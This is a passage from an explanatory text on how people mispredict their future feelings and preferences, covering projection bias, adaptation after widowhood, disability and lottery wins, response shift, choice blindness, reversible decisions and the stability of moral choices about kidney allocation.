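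Both projection bias and the focusing illusion could explain why healthy people are too gloomy about illness. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson in which healthy people did exercises meant to widen their attention beyond the illness. The exercises lowered their estimates of patients' quality of life, whereas the focusing illusion predicts a rise. Prompting people to think about adaptation sometimes raised the estimates. These results favour projection bias, although the attention exercises may have backfired by reminding people of activities that illness would spoil. Wilson and colleagues had doubted that imagining an ordinary day would do much to correct forecasts about major events.

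Projection bias is easier to isolate where tastes change quickly. People tend to value an object more once they own it. In one experiment, owners of a coffee mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while non-owners offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39, and owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93. Putting these averages into the formula gives an α of about 0.44 for non-owners and 0.46 for owners. These participants were guessing other people's prices, but Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which people predicted their own. They imagined owning a mug and named a selling price, then asked for more once they had it.

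Hunger offers another test. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose now what they would receive in a week: fruit, or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. There were 50 people in each of the four groups, and these are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

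| When choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 44% |
| Just after lunch | 54% | 26% |

(These figures come from the numbers of people in each group; other figures in the paper imply 56 and 42 per cent for the two mixed groups.)

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their choices. We can estimate how much by assuming that the groups whose hunger would be the same at both times chose what people really want in each state. On that assumption, 26 per cent of hungry people choosing for a time after lunch should have picked an unhealthy snack, but 44 per cent did, so they made about two-thirds of the necessary adjustment. Across both groups whose hunger would change, the results correspond to an α of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though only loosely, because the shares of people choosing a snack are not utilities.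 Time of day is also an imperfect measure of hunger, since people may be more tired late in the afternoon.

The researchers returned a week later and let everyone choose again on the spot. In the group that made both choices just after lunch, 37 of the 50 people had first asked for fruit, but 62 per cent of those 37 now took an unhealthy snack. Projection bias cannot easily explain this, because they should have been about equally hungry both times. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the pull of immediate pleasure, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. People may expect to change their minds and choose early to try to restrain themselves. A reversal is therefore good evidence of misprediction only if the person did not expect it.

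Loewenstein and colleagues also apply their formula to shopping. Suppose a winter coat will last for 100 days of wear and is worth an average of $2 a day to its owner, or $200 in all. On a freezing day, it feels worth $4 a day. A shopper with an α of 0.3 will value the coat at $260 that day and buy it for $230. When it arrives in milder weather, they may see that it isn't worth the price and return it.

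In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found signs of this in real orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if they had ordered it on a day that was 30°F colder. The effect is modest, but these customers were spending their own money, and the returns suggest that some regretted the purchase.

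Weather can influence purchases in other ways. In their study of advance ticket orders for an outdoor cinema, Buchheim and Kolaska note that buyers may expect today's weather to continue, or that the current weather may make some features of an option stand out. Someone who buys a coat because they wrongly expect a cold month has misjudged the weather but may still know their own tastes.

An assessor should suspect projection bias when a forecast depends on a passing state, such as pain or fear, that will be different when the person lives with the outcome. The clearest sign is that the forecast changes from one day to another although the person has learned nothing new about the options. The bias is harder to spot this way when the change is slow, such as getting used to a stoma, because a patient who has never had one will be unused to it every time the assessor asks.

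### Predicting how tastes and values will change

People sometimes rely on a general theory of how tastes develop that is wrong for them, and they can overestimate change as well as underestimate it. In *Predicting a Changing Taste*, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell (1992) had people repeatedly eat the same food, such as plain yoghurt, and predict how their liking for it would change. The changes that individuals predicted had almost no relation to the changes they experienced. Read and van Leeuwen note that people in this research greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of food and music.

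The formula for projection bias excludes this mistake, because the predicted change in it never exceeds the actual change. Noise may be another exception. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to find it more and more irritating. So an assessor cannot assume that a person's tastes will change further in the direction they expect. One warning sign is a forecast that rests on a maxim, such as "you can get used to anything", with no example from the person's own life.

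Over longer periods, people may underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Some reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next. Among young, middle-aged and older people alike, the reported change was greater than the predicted change. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier perform now.

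The main comparison was between different people, such as 30-year-olds predicting their next decade and 40-year-olds recalling the same decade. If the two generations are alike, a gap between predicted and recalled change shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which. The 30-year-olds may be underestimating how much they will change, or the 40-year-olds may be exaggerating how much they have changed. In support of the second possibility, Read and van Leeuwen cite evidence that people who believe everyone grows more conservative with age remember themselves as having been more liberal than they were. They also cite evidence of the opposite error, in which people remember their old attitudes as much like their present ones, which would hide change.

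A stronger test would measure the same people's values at the start and end of the decade and compare the actual change with the one they had predicted. People answer questionnaires a little differently each time, so researchers would still have to avoid counting those differences as changes in values.

If the illusion is real, it matters most for choices that bind someone for decades. An assessor might look for a person who readily describes how their priorities have changed but treats their present ones as final. This pattern is only a reason to ask more questions, since some people's values stay much the same.

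### Why experience often fails to correct the errors

Experience does not always prevent wrong predictions. The employees in Amsterdam misjudged the effect of hunger, which they had felt nearly every day of their lives. Even knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that someone could be well aware that they buy too much when hungry and still do it on every shopping trip.

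One reason people can fail to learn from a wrong prediction is that they misremember it. Tom Meyvis, Rebecca Ratner and Jonathan Levav (2010) tested this in five studies, including ones on a Super Bowl defeat, a presidential election and an important purchase. People mispredicted how they would feel and later remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. They seem to start from their present feelings when recalling a prediction. Someone who expected to be miserable but feels fine may remember expecting to feel fine, and so see no error to learn from. People learned more from their mistakes when the researchers reminded them of their actual predictions.

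People can also misremember how they felt. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated how happy they had been after the 1996 presidential election, though by less than people had overestimated in advance. If the memory of a forecast shifts towards the experience, or the memory of the experience shifts towards the forecast, the forecasting error will look smaller than it was.

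People may also notice that past events mattered less than expected but fail to apply the lesson. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which one group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, while another group judged how similar changes had affected theirs over the previous ten. The first group expected much larger effects than the second reported.

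A patient's claim that "I always know how I'll cope" is therefore weak evidence, even if they have had serious operations before. A prediction they wrote down or told someone before an earlier operation is better evidence, if there is also a record of how they felt afterwards.

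## Checking predictions about major life events

Few people can check a prediction about bereavement or disability against their own experience, because most such events happen to them once or never. They can still compare it with what happened to other people, but researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how far people usually recover from a bad event or get used to a good one.

### The hedonic treadmill

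The idea that people adapt to almost anything grew out of research on perception. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace it to the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed in the 1940s that people judge a new stimulus against an average of earlier ones. Someone used to lifting light objects will find a suitcase heavy, but after a few weeks of lifting heavier things may find it light. In 1971 Brickman and Campbell applied this to happiness. On their account, a pay rise pleases people until the new salary becomes their standard, and then they need another rise to feel the same pleasure. They called this the hedonic treadmill and concluded that everyone eventually returns to a neutral state, whatever happens.

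If people always adapted fully to major life events, long-range forecasting would be easy, since the correct prediction for any event would be that it makes no lasting difference to happiness. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman offered the first evidence for full adaptation in 1978. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, and also studied people with paraplegia. They concluded that the winners were no happier than the people from the same areas, and that the people with paraplegia were not much less happy than people who could walk.

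Twenty-two winners are too few to support that conclusion. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, converted the result to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations in happiness for every $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was $1.18 million in 2011 prices, so the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Even if the winners were a good deal happier than their neighbours, or somewhat less happy, the study would probably not have detected the difference.

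The happiness gap for people with paraplegia was larger than many readers thought. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, recalculated it from the original figures and got about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. People in bad circumstances usually still rate their happiness above the middle of the scale, which can make a large loss look small.

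The 1978 study also compared different people at one point in time. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) points out that people with paraplegia may have been happier than average before their accidents, because outgoing people are more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries. In that case the comparison would understate how much happiness they lost.

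### Following the same people for years

Panel studies avoid this problem by interviewing the same people every year, so researchers can compare each person's satisfaction before and after an event. Clark and colleagues analysed more than 130,000 interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel, conducted from 1984 to 2003. They estimated how each of six events affected life satisfaction in each of the years before and after it. If people adapt completely, the effect should shrink to zero as the years pass.

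The results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoffs, but men showed little sign of getting used to unemployment. Many people who lose a job soon find another, which may explain why the effect of a layoff faded but the effect of staying unemployed did not.

Other analyses of the same panel found less recovery. Diener and colleagues report that marriage raised satisfaction only briefly, widowed people took about eight years to get close to their old level, and divorce and layoffs had long-lasting effects. The largest losses followed disability. In two national panels, people certified as 100 per cent disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before their disability, and disabled people in general recovered very little over an average of seven years. In *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being*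 (2007), Richard Lucas concludes that some adaptation occurs, but that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability are all associated with lasting changes in happiness.

Analyses of the same panel can disagree partly because the amount of recovery depends on the baseline. Satisfaction often starts to fall before the event. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) found that Germans who divorced were 0.507 points less satisfied on an 11-point scale in the year before the divorce than they had been more than four years before it, and 0.266 points less satisfied in the year after. Divorce therefore looks like a loss compared with the earlier level but an improvement compared with the year before. Sample size also matters. Clark and colleagues observed only 123 men who became widowers, so they could easily have missed a lasting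 effect.

A forecaster who assumes full recovery from every major life event will be wrong about disability and long unemployment. For widowhood and divorce, substantial recovery over several years is a safer prediction than a specific time by which recovery will be complete.

### Lottery winners 5 to 22 years later

Research on good events has concentrated on marriage and money. For money, the Swedish study by Lindqvist and colleagues is much stronger than the one from Illinois. In 2016 they surveyed 3,362 lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. They compared people who had had the same chance of winning each amount, so only luck determined who in each group won more. In one lottery, they matched each large-prize winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the others, they compared people who had won different amounts in the same year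 under the same rules.

For every $100,000 won after tax, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $500,000 would add about 0.35 points. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were significantly smaller, and neither was clearly different from zero.

The gain in satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, larger than the overall figure. Early and late winners may differ in other ways. Nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so some of the initial pleasure may have worn off before then. But satisfaction had not fallen all the way back to its old level, as the treadmill theory predicts it would.

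Lottery winners were more satisfied mainly with their finances, which could statistically account for 73 per cent of the gain in overall satisfaction. Earlier research on Swedish winners found that they spent the money slowly and worked only slightly less, contrary to the popular belief that winners squander their prizes.

Someone who expects a large win to leave them more satisfied with their life is probably right. The evidence that they will feel better from day to day is much weaker. The mental health questionnaire asked how often people had experienced various good and bad feelings in the past two weeks, and the money made little detectable difference to their answers. Satisfaction and feelings can also diverge without a windfall. Diener and colleagues analysed Australian data in which older people reported less positive feeling than younger people but more satisfaction with their work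 and homes.

### Five-year forecasts made soon after the event

The Swedish survey did not record what players had expected, but Odermatt and Stutzer had data on both expectations and outcomes. From 1991 to 2004, people in the German panel rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how satisfied they were with their lives, all things considered, and then how they thought they would feel in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecast each person made in the first interview after a major event with that person's satisfaction about five years later.

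Neither question mentioned the event, which answers much of Levine and colleagues' objection that forecasters misread questions about their general happiness. The German interviews sometimes asked about changes in the family just before the satisfaction questions, but predictions in those years did not differ significantly from those in other years.

The raw figures for widowhood show a large gap. Newly widowed people predicted an average of 5.80 for five years ahead, and satisfaction at that point averaged 6.84. The bereavement may not explain all of this, because older people tend to be too pessimistic about their future satisfaction anyway. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore used each person's earlier answers as a baseline, in most cases those from more than three years before the event. They estimated how far the event had shifted the person's forecast from that baseline, and how far it had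 shifted their actual satisfaction five years on. The difference between the two is the error in this table, where a minus sign means that people were too pessimistic:

| Event | Actual effect at first interview | Predicted effect in five years | Actual effect five years later | Error | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | 0.017 | −0.634 | 0.504 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 | 0.326 |
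| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 | 0.560 |
| Marriage | 0.345 | 0.202 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.483 |
| Separation | −0.598 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 0.046 | |
| Divorce | −0.266 | 0.104 | −0.035 | 0.139 | |

The last column gives the share of the change after the first interview that people failed to foresee:

α = (predicted effect − actual effect five years later) / (effect at first interview − actual effect five years later)

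For widowhood:

α = (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017) = −0.634 / −1.258 = 0.504

Widowed people recovered by 1.258 points in all, but they had predicted only about half of this, 0.624 points. In the second year after the death, they were 0.481 points below their baseline, already closer to it than the 0.617 points below that they had predicted for the fifth year.

Newly married people made the opposite mistake and foresaw only about half of the decline in their extra satisfaction. The errors for marriage and disability are less certain than those for widowhood and unemployment, because they were statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Odermatt and Stutzer looked only at people for whom they had both a forecast and an outcome, the error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size.

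After a separation, people were much less satisfied than before, yet they expected to recover fully within five years, and on average they did. The students in Texas who imagined a break-up had not foreseen such a recovery, but they were not going through a break-up themselves. People who have separated may know that they are in the worst part of it. The estimates for separation and divorce are too imprecise to rule out a modest bias in either direction. For separation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average error runs from about −0.19 to 0.28.

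### Unexpected adaptation or unexpected good luck

A widow can be too pessimistic because she does not realize she will get used to living alone, or because she does not expect to meet someone new. The α in the table reflects both mistakes, while the α in the formula for projection bias reflects only mistakes about a person's own tastes.

To separate these explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later. These people cannot have been too pessimistic about finding a new partner, because they did not find one. They still underestimated their satisfaction by 0.627 points, almost exactly as much as widowed people in general. People who remained disabled underestimated theirs by 0.323 points. Most likely, both groups failed to foresee that they would adapt.

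Those who stayed unemployed for five years did not adapt, and their predictions had, if anything, been too optimistic, though this group was small. The recovery that unemployed people in general failed to predict may therefore have come mostly from finding work. Someone who has just lost a job has more reason to ask how likely they are to find another than to expect that they will get used to being unemployed.

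This comparison could mislead if the people who grieved most made the most pessimistic predictions and were also the least likely to find a new partner. Odermatt and Stutzer found no evidence that those who stayed widowed had been especially pessimistic at the start. They also considered whether pessimists might be more likely to lose their jobs. Among 358 people who became unemployed because their workplace closed, a cause unrelated to their outlook, the prediction error was 0.494 points, more than twice the error for unemployment in general.

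Tact might also distort the forecasts. A recently widowed man may not want to tell an interviewer that he expects to be happy again in five years. But people filled in about a third of the questionnaires without an interviewer present, and their forecasts were at least as inaccurate as the others.

The order of the questions is a stronger objection. People always rated their present satisfaction first, and may have chosen a number close to it for the future without much thought. Odermatt and Stutzer reply that this habit should have produced errors after every event, including separation. That shows people did not always copy their first answer, but those with no clear idea of the future may still have done so.

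### From an average to one person

All these forecasters had already lived through the event, so they knew how the first months felt and only had to predict what would come next. Someone deciding whether to marry, or whether to have an operation that leaves a stoma, must also predict the initial effect, and could easily make a larger error. People also don't choose widowhood, disability or most job losses. Odermatt and Stutzer acknowledge that how far their results apply to the predictions people make when choosing is an open question.

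People who married or became unemployed for a second time tended to make smaller prediction errors than those doing so for the first time. This suggests that experiencing an event helps people make better predictions the next time, but the analysis was exploratory, and people who marry twice may differ from those who marry once.

Average errors are also a poor guide to any one person's error. The largest, 0.634 points for widowhood, is about a third of the standard deviation of life satisfaction in the sample (1.76 points). Because people vary so much, some widowed people will have recovered less than they predicted. Long-term happiness also changes for some people and not for others. Diener and colleagues describe a study that followed Germans for 17 years and compared their satisfaction in the first five years with their satisfaction in the last five. It had changed significantly for 24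 per cent, and for 9 per cent the change was about two standard deviations or more.

Radjenovic, Rupprecht and Nikitin (2025), in *Navigating life's twists and turns*, asked 6,688 adults, nearly all in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which of 19 events in the past two years had affected their lives most. The list included the loss of someone close, a serious illness and the birth of a child. The event they chose accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in their life satisfaction, so knowing only that someone has been bereaved gives little basis for guessing how satisfied they are. The researchers surveyed each person once, so they could not tell how much an event had changed anyone's satisfaction.

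A counsellor can fairly tell a new widow that people in her position usually recover more than they expect, but would be wrong to tell her that she certainly will. Her own health, money and friendships may predict her recovery better than the average does.

### When patients and the public disagree about an illness

People with a serious illness or disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Diener and colleagues cite the 1978 research on paraplegia and a study by Riis and colleagues (2005) of patients on dialysis for kidney failure. They add that such a gap shows that outsiders predict badly but doesn't show that the patients have adapted.

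Healthy people can overestimate how much an illness lowers quality of life even when the actual loss is serious. Suppose they expect life with some illness to rate 3 out of 10, and patients rate it 6. If the patients would have said 8 before they fell ill, the illness has lowered their rating by two points, while healthy people expected a drop of five. To measure adaptation, researchers need the patients' earlier ratings or ratings from similar people who are well. Reviews of research on spinal cord injury compare injured people with the general population and find that injured people are less happy by a moderate to large margin.

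A doctor choosing a treatment may recommend too much risk to avoid an illness if they rely on the public's estimate of how bad it is, and too little if they hear only that patients "adapt".

People who have experienced a condition can disagree about it, so asking them does not settle the matter. Smith and colleagues found that former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy about as low as the public did, while current patients valued it more highly. If the public's values were low only because of inexperience, former patients should have agreed with current ones.

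Faulty memory may explain this, but there are other possibilities. Someone whose bowels work normally again may judge the colostomy by their present tastes, which is projection bias applied to the past. The two groups may also have had different experiences, since former patients had stomas that surgeons could reverse. A patient considering surgery could reasonably ask people living with a stoma what an ordinary day is like, and ask former patients what changed when it was gone. (Whether a value that someone formed by adapting should count for less is a separate question.)

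### Changes in how people use the scale

Higher ratings may not mean that people feel better. Suppose a widow rates her life at 4 soon after her husband's death and predicts that she will rate it at 5 in five years. Five years later, she rates it at 7. She may feel much better than she expected. Or she may have stopped comparing her life with her life when she was married and started comparing it with the lives of other widows, so that she now gives a 7 to what she would once have called a 5. In that case, she correctly predicted how she would feel but not how she would use the scale.

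Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in how a person uses a rating scale. Differences in how people use a scale can also distort comparisons between groups. A patient who says that their health is "good" may mean good for someone with their illness, while a healthy person may have perfect health in mind.

Response shift can be hard to distinguish from hedonic adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer note that it is unclear whether people who adopt a new standard actually come to feel better or only describe the same experience differently. The widow may take real comfort from comparing herself with others who are worse off, in which case her new standard would be one of the ways she adapted.

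The timing of a shift also matters. If the widow's standard changed when her husband died and then stayed the same, the change would affect her forecast and her later rating equally, because she gave both after his death. The estimate of her forecasting error would still be sound, but the estimate of her recovery might not be, because it compares her ratings from before and after the death.

Researchers can look for a shift in standards by asking people to rate an earlier period again. Suppose the widow rated the first year 4 at the time and now rates it 6. If her memory is accurate, her standard has become more generous. If she still rates it 4, her standard has probably not changed.

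Odermatt and Stutzer could run a similar test because the German panel had also asked people how satisfied they had been the year before. For widowhood and unemployment, these recalled ratings did not differ significantly from the ratings people had given at the time. The test was not suitable for disability or marriage because the people who answered the extra question showed no systematic change in satisfaction after those events.

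The test could miss a change in standards in two ways. A more generous standard would raise the rating of the past year, but remembering that year as worse than it was would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out. A standard might also drift too slowly to detect from one year to the next but still change substantially over five years. The results make response shift a less likely explanation for the error in widowhood, but they do not rule it out.

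Researchers can also ask questions that depend less on a personal standard. They can ask how often someone felt tense or cheerful in the past two weeks, as the Swedish survey did, though people may also change what they mean by "often". They can also ask what a person would give up to be rid of a condition. A year of life means the same to different people, while "6 out of 10" may not. In the study by Bossema and colleagues, patients with a permanent stoma would give up much less lifetime to avoid one than patients without one would. A change in how people use rating scales is therefore unlikely to explain this difference, but it could still reflect what patients have learned about living with a stoma, a change in what they want, or differences that existed before their operations.

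## Checking whether there is a settled preference to predict

People may grow fond of whatever they have chosen. A patient who chose surgery and says a year later that it was the right decision might have said the same about watch-and-wait. In that case, their contentment is poor evidence that surgery was better for them. If, before choosing, a patient wants surgery on Monday and watch-and-wait on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, there may be no settled preference for a forecast to match.

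### Whether choosing an option makes people like it more

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank them all again. On average, they place the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down an art print they liked can ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good after all.

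In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern can appear even if nobody's tastes change. A ranking is only a rough measure of what someone likes, and their later choice gives more information. Suppose 100 people rank print A seventh and print B ninth, two places apart. In fact, 75 of them would normally rank A four places above B, and the other 25 would rank B four places above A. Everyone then chooses the print they prefer and ranks the prints again, this time accurately.

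For the 75 who chose A, the gap in favour of their chosen print grows from two places to four, a change of 2. The 25 who chose B had it two places below A and now have it four places above, a change of 6. The average change in favour of the chosen print is:

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3

An experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed people's rankings by three places, although nobody's tastes had changed. The error comes from sorting people by what they chose. Across the whole group, A still ranks two places above B on average.

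Many experimenters had used a comparison group that ranked the items twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. They usually dropped the participants who chose the lower-ranked item, about a quarter of the total, but they could not tell who in the comparison group would have made the same choice, so they could not drop those people too.

Chen and Risen addressed this by having everyone choose, but at different times. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before ranking all the prints again. The other half made this choice after the second ranking, and did not know beforehand that it was coming. Among those who chose first, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one. Among those who had not yet chosen, the print they would later choose had already gained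 1.75 places. The difference was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 100 students who knew they would receive the print they chose, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. So about half of the apparent effect was present before anyone had chosen. The remaining one-place difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the first experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

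Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong in general, although it holds in a particular case. The experiments do not depend on the proof and still show that the traditional design exaggerates the effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also note that the pattern appears when people choose blind and their choices cannot reveal what they already liked.

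Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of free-choice experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences (*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, 2021). But Alós-Ferrer and Granic argue that earlier evidence has serious shortcomings (*Does choice change preferences?*, 2021). In a large online experiment with a plan registered in advance, they found no sign that choosing an option makes people like it more, at least for decisions involving risk.

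The effect therefore seems to be real in some settings, but smaller than psychologists believed for fifty years. Even a shift of one place in a ranking of fifteen could change which of two almost equally liked options a person prefers, though it could hardly turn a disliked option into a favourite. So a patient's later contentment is weakest as evidence that a decision was right when the decision was close, which is when a doctor would most want that evidence.

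### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

The reasons a person gives for a preference can be an unreliable guide to whether it is settled, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked 120 people which face was more attractive in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times with each person, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

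People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often, but it made no difference whether the two faces were alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to detect the swaps "choice blindness".

Independent raters judged the reasons people gave for the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other face. A few described the face they had originally picked, which suggests they had kept some trace of the real choice.

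Detection rates vary. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants noticed 40.5 per cent of 264 altered responses. Some people may also notice a swap without mentioning it, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of this from behaviour and pupil size. If so, "blindness" is too strong a word for some cases, but a person who half-notices a swap and still defends the wrong choice is no more reliable about their own reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same effect when 50 people compared pairs of AI-written answers. They let 91 per cent of 200 swaps pass, and their justifications for the swapped choices were as long as those for their real ones.

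Wu also cites experiments in which the swap affected what people wanted afterwards. People who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and people whose political answers the experimenters had secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here. These people had originally chosen the other option, so their later preference cannot simply reflect one they already had.

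Few people have thought much about which of two strangers is more attractive, but a patient who chose watch-and-wait would notice if the hospital prepared them for surgery. The patient might more plausibly misremember how they had weighed the options. If a doctor wrongly recalls that the patient cared most about avoiding a second operation, the patient may agree and explain why it mattered. An assessor should therefore ask for the patient's reasons before suggesting any.

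### Reversible and final choices

People's feelings about a choice also depend on whether they can still change it. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes an experiment in which Harvard students on a photography course printed two of their own pictures and gave one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and others could not. Two days later, students whose choice was final had come to favour the print they kept more than students who could still swap did. Only one student asked for a swap. Another group, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the option to swap to make no difference.

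Students in that experiment knew the rule before they chose, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a second experiment with 60 students. Each chose between the posters they had ranked third and fourth out of nine, and only then learned whether they could exchange their choice during the next month. Some of the students ranked the posters again 15 minutes later. Those whose choice was final ranked their chosen poster higher than before, but those who could exchange it did not. The flaw in the free-choice experiment cannot explain this difference, because both groups had chosen before they ranked the posters again. However, this comparison included only 29 people, and the result was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

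When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their posters. This may be another case of immune neglect, since people seem to start making the best of an outcome only when they are stuck with it. But someone can reasonably want a way out even if having one makes them somewhat less satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the consequences are unclear and a bad mistake is possible, as with a job or a marriage.

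Later research supports the basic finding. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) concludes that reversible decisions consistently bring less satisfaction and more regret than final ones. Most follow-up experiments tried to explain the effect rather than repeat the original studies exactly. In *Keeping one's options open*, people kept thinking about a decision while they could still change it, which left them less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind) and was linked to more regret. In the Leiden Psychology Blog post *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a researcher in this area explains that an open option draws people's attention to whatever makes them less satisfied with their choice.

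The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. In *Reversibility*, Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020) found it when people chose by quality, and they contrast such choices with ones based on taste.

The stoma study by Smith and colleagues suggests that something similar happens with serious misfortunes, since only the patients with a permanent stoma became more satisfied. Patients also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89, while the temporary group went from 5.80 to 5.29. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they still hope to undo it, or that they compare their present life with the better one they expect.

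These patients did not choose between a permanent and a temporary stoma. The type depended mostly on their anatomy, so the groups are less likely to have differed in temperament from the start. Selection during the study is more worrying, because surgeons had reversed 13 of the temporary stomas by the six-month survey and Smith and colleagues left out those patients' later ratings. The patients still waiting for a reversal may have been the ones with complications or delays, which could have lowered their satisfaction for reasons unrelated to hope.

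If people come to accept an outcome because it is final, their satisfaction does not show that it was the better one, since they might have come to accept the alternative too. Likewise, a patient's unhappiness with a reversible arrangement does not show that the patient chose badly. Smith and colleagues say it would probably make no sense for doctors to recommend a permanent stoma when a temporary one is possible.

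### When the same question gets different answers

To find out whether someone has a settled preference before they choose, an assessor can ask the same question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, their time on the waiting list and any past violent crimes.

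Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the details and the position of the patients shuffled to make earlier answers harder to remember. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their most common answer. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less so when the details were evenly split. People who weighed many details were also less consistent than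 people who relied on a few.

Slower answers were also slightly less consistent. Hard cases take more time and make people more likely to change their minds, so thinking longer probably did not itself make people less consistent.

An inconsistent answer may be a slip, or the person may have started to decide in a different way. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues used each person's 60 answers in a session to fit a statistical model of how much weight they gave to each detail. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's answers to 10,000 random pairs and measured how far the predictions agreed, allowing for chance:

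model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The model should be unsteady when a person's priorities change, but fairly steady when their priorities stay the same and their answers vary only because of occasional slips. Agreement between models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

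Keswani and colleagues divided people at the midpoint on each measure, which produced four groups:

| Repeated answers | Model across sessions | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on the details that mattered most to them |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Also simplified, but began by weighing more details |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many details, with little change |
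| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Changed the weight they gave to different details substantially |

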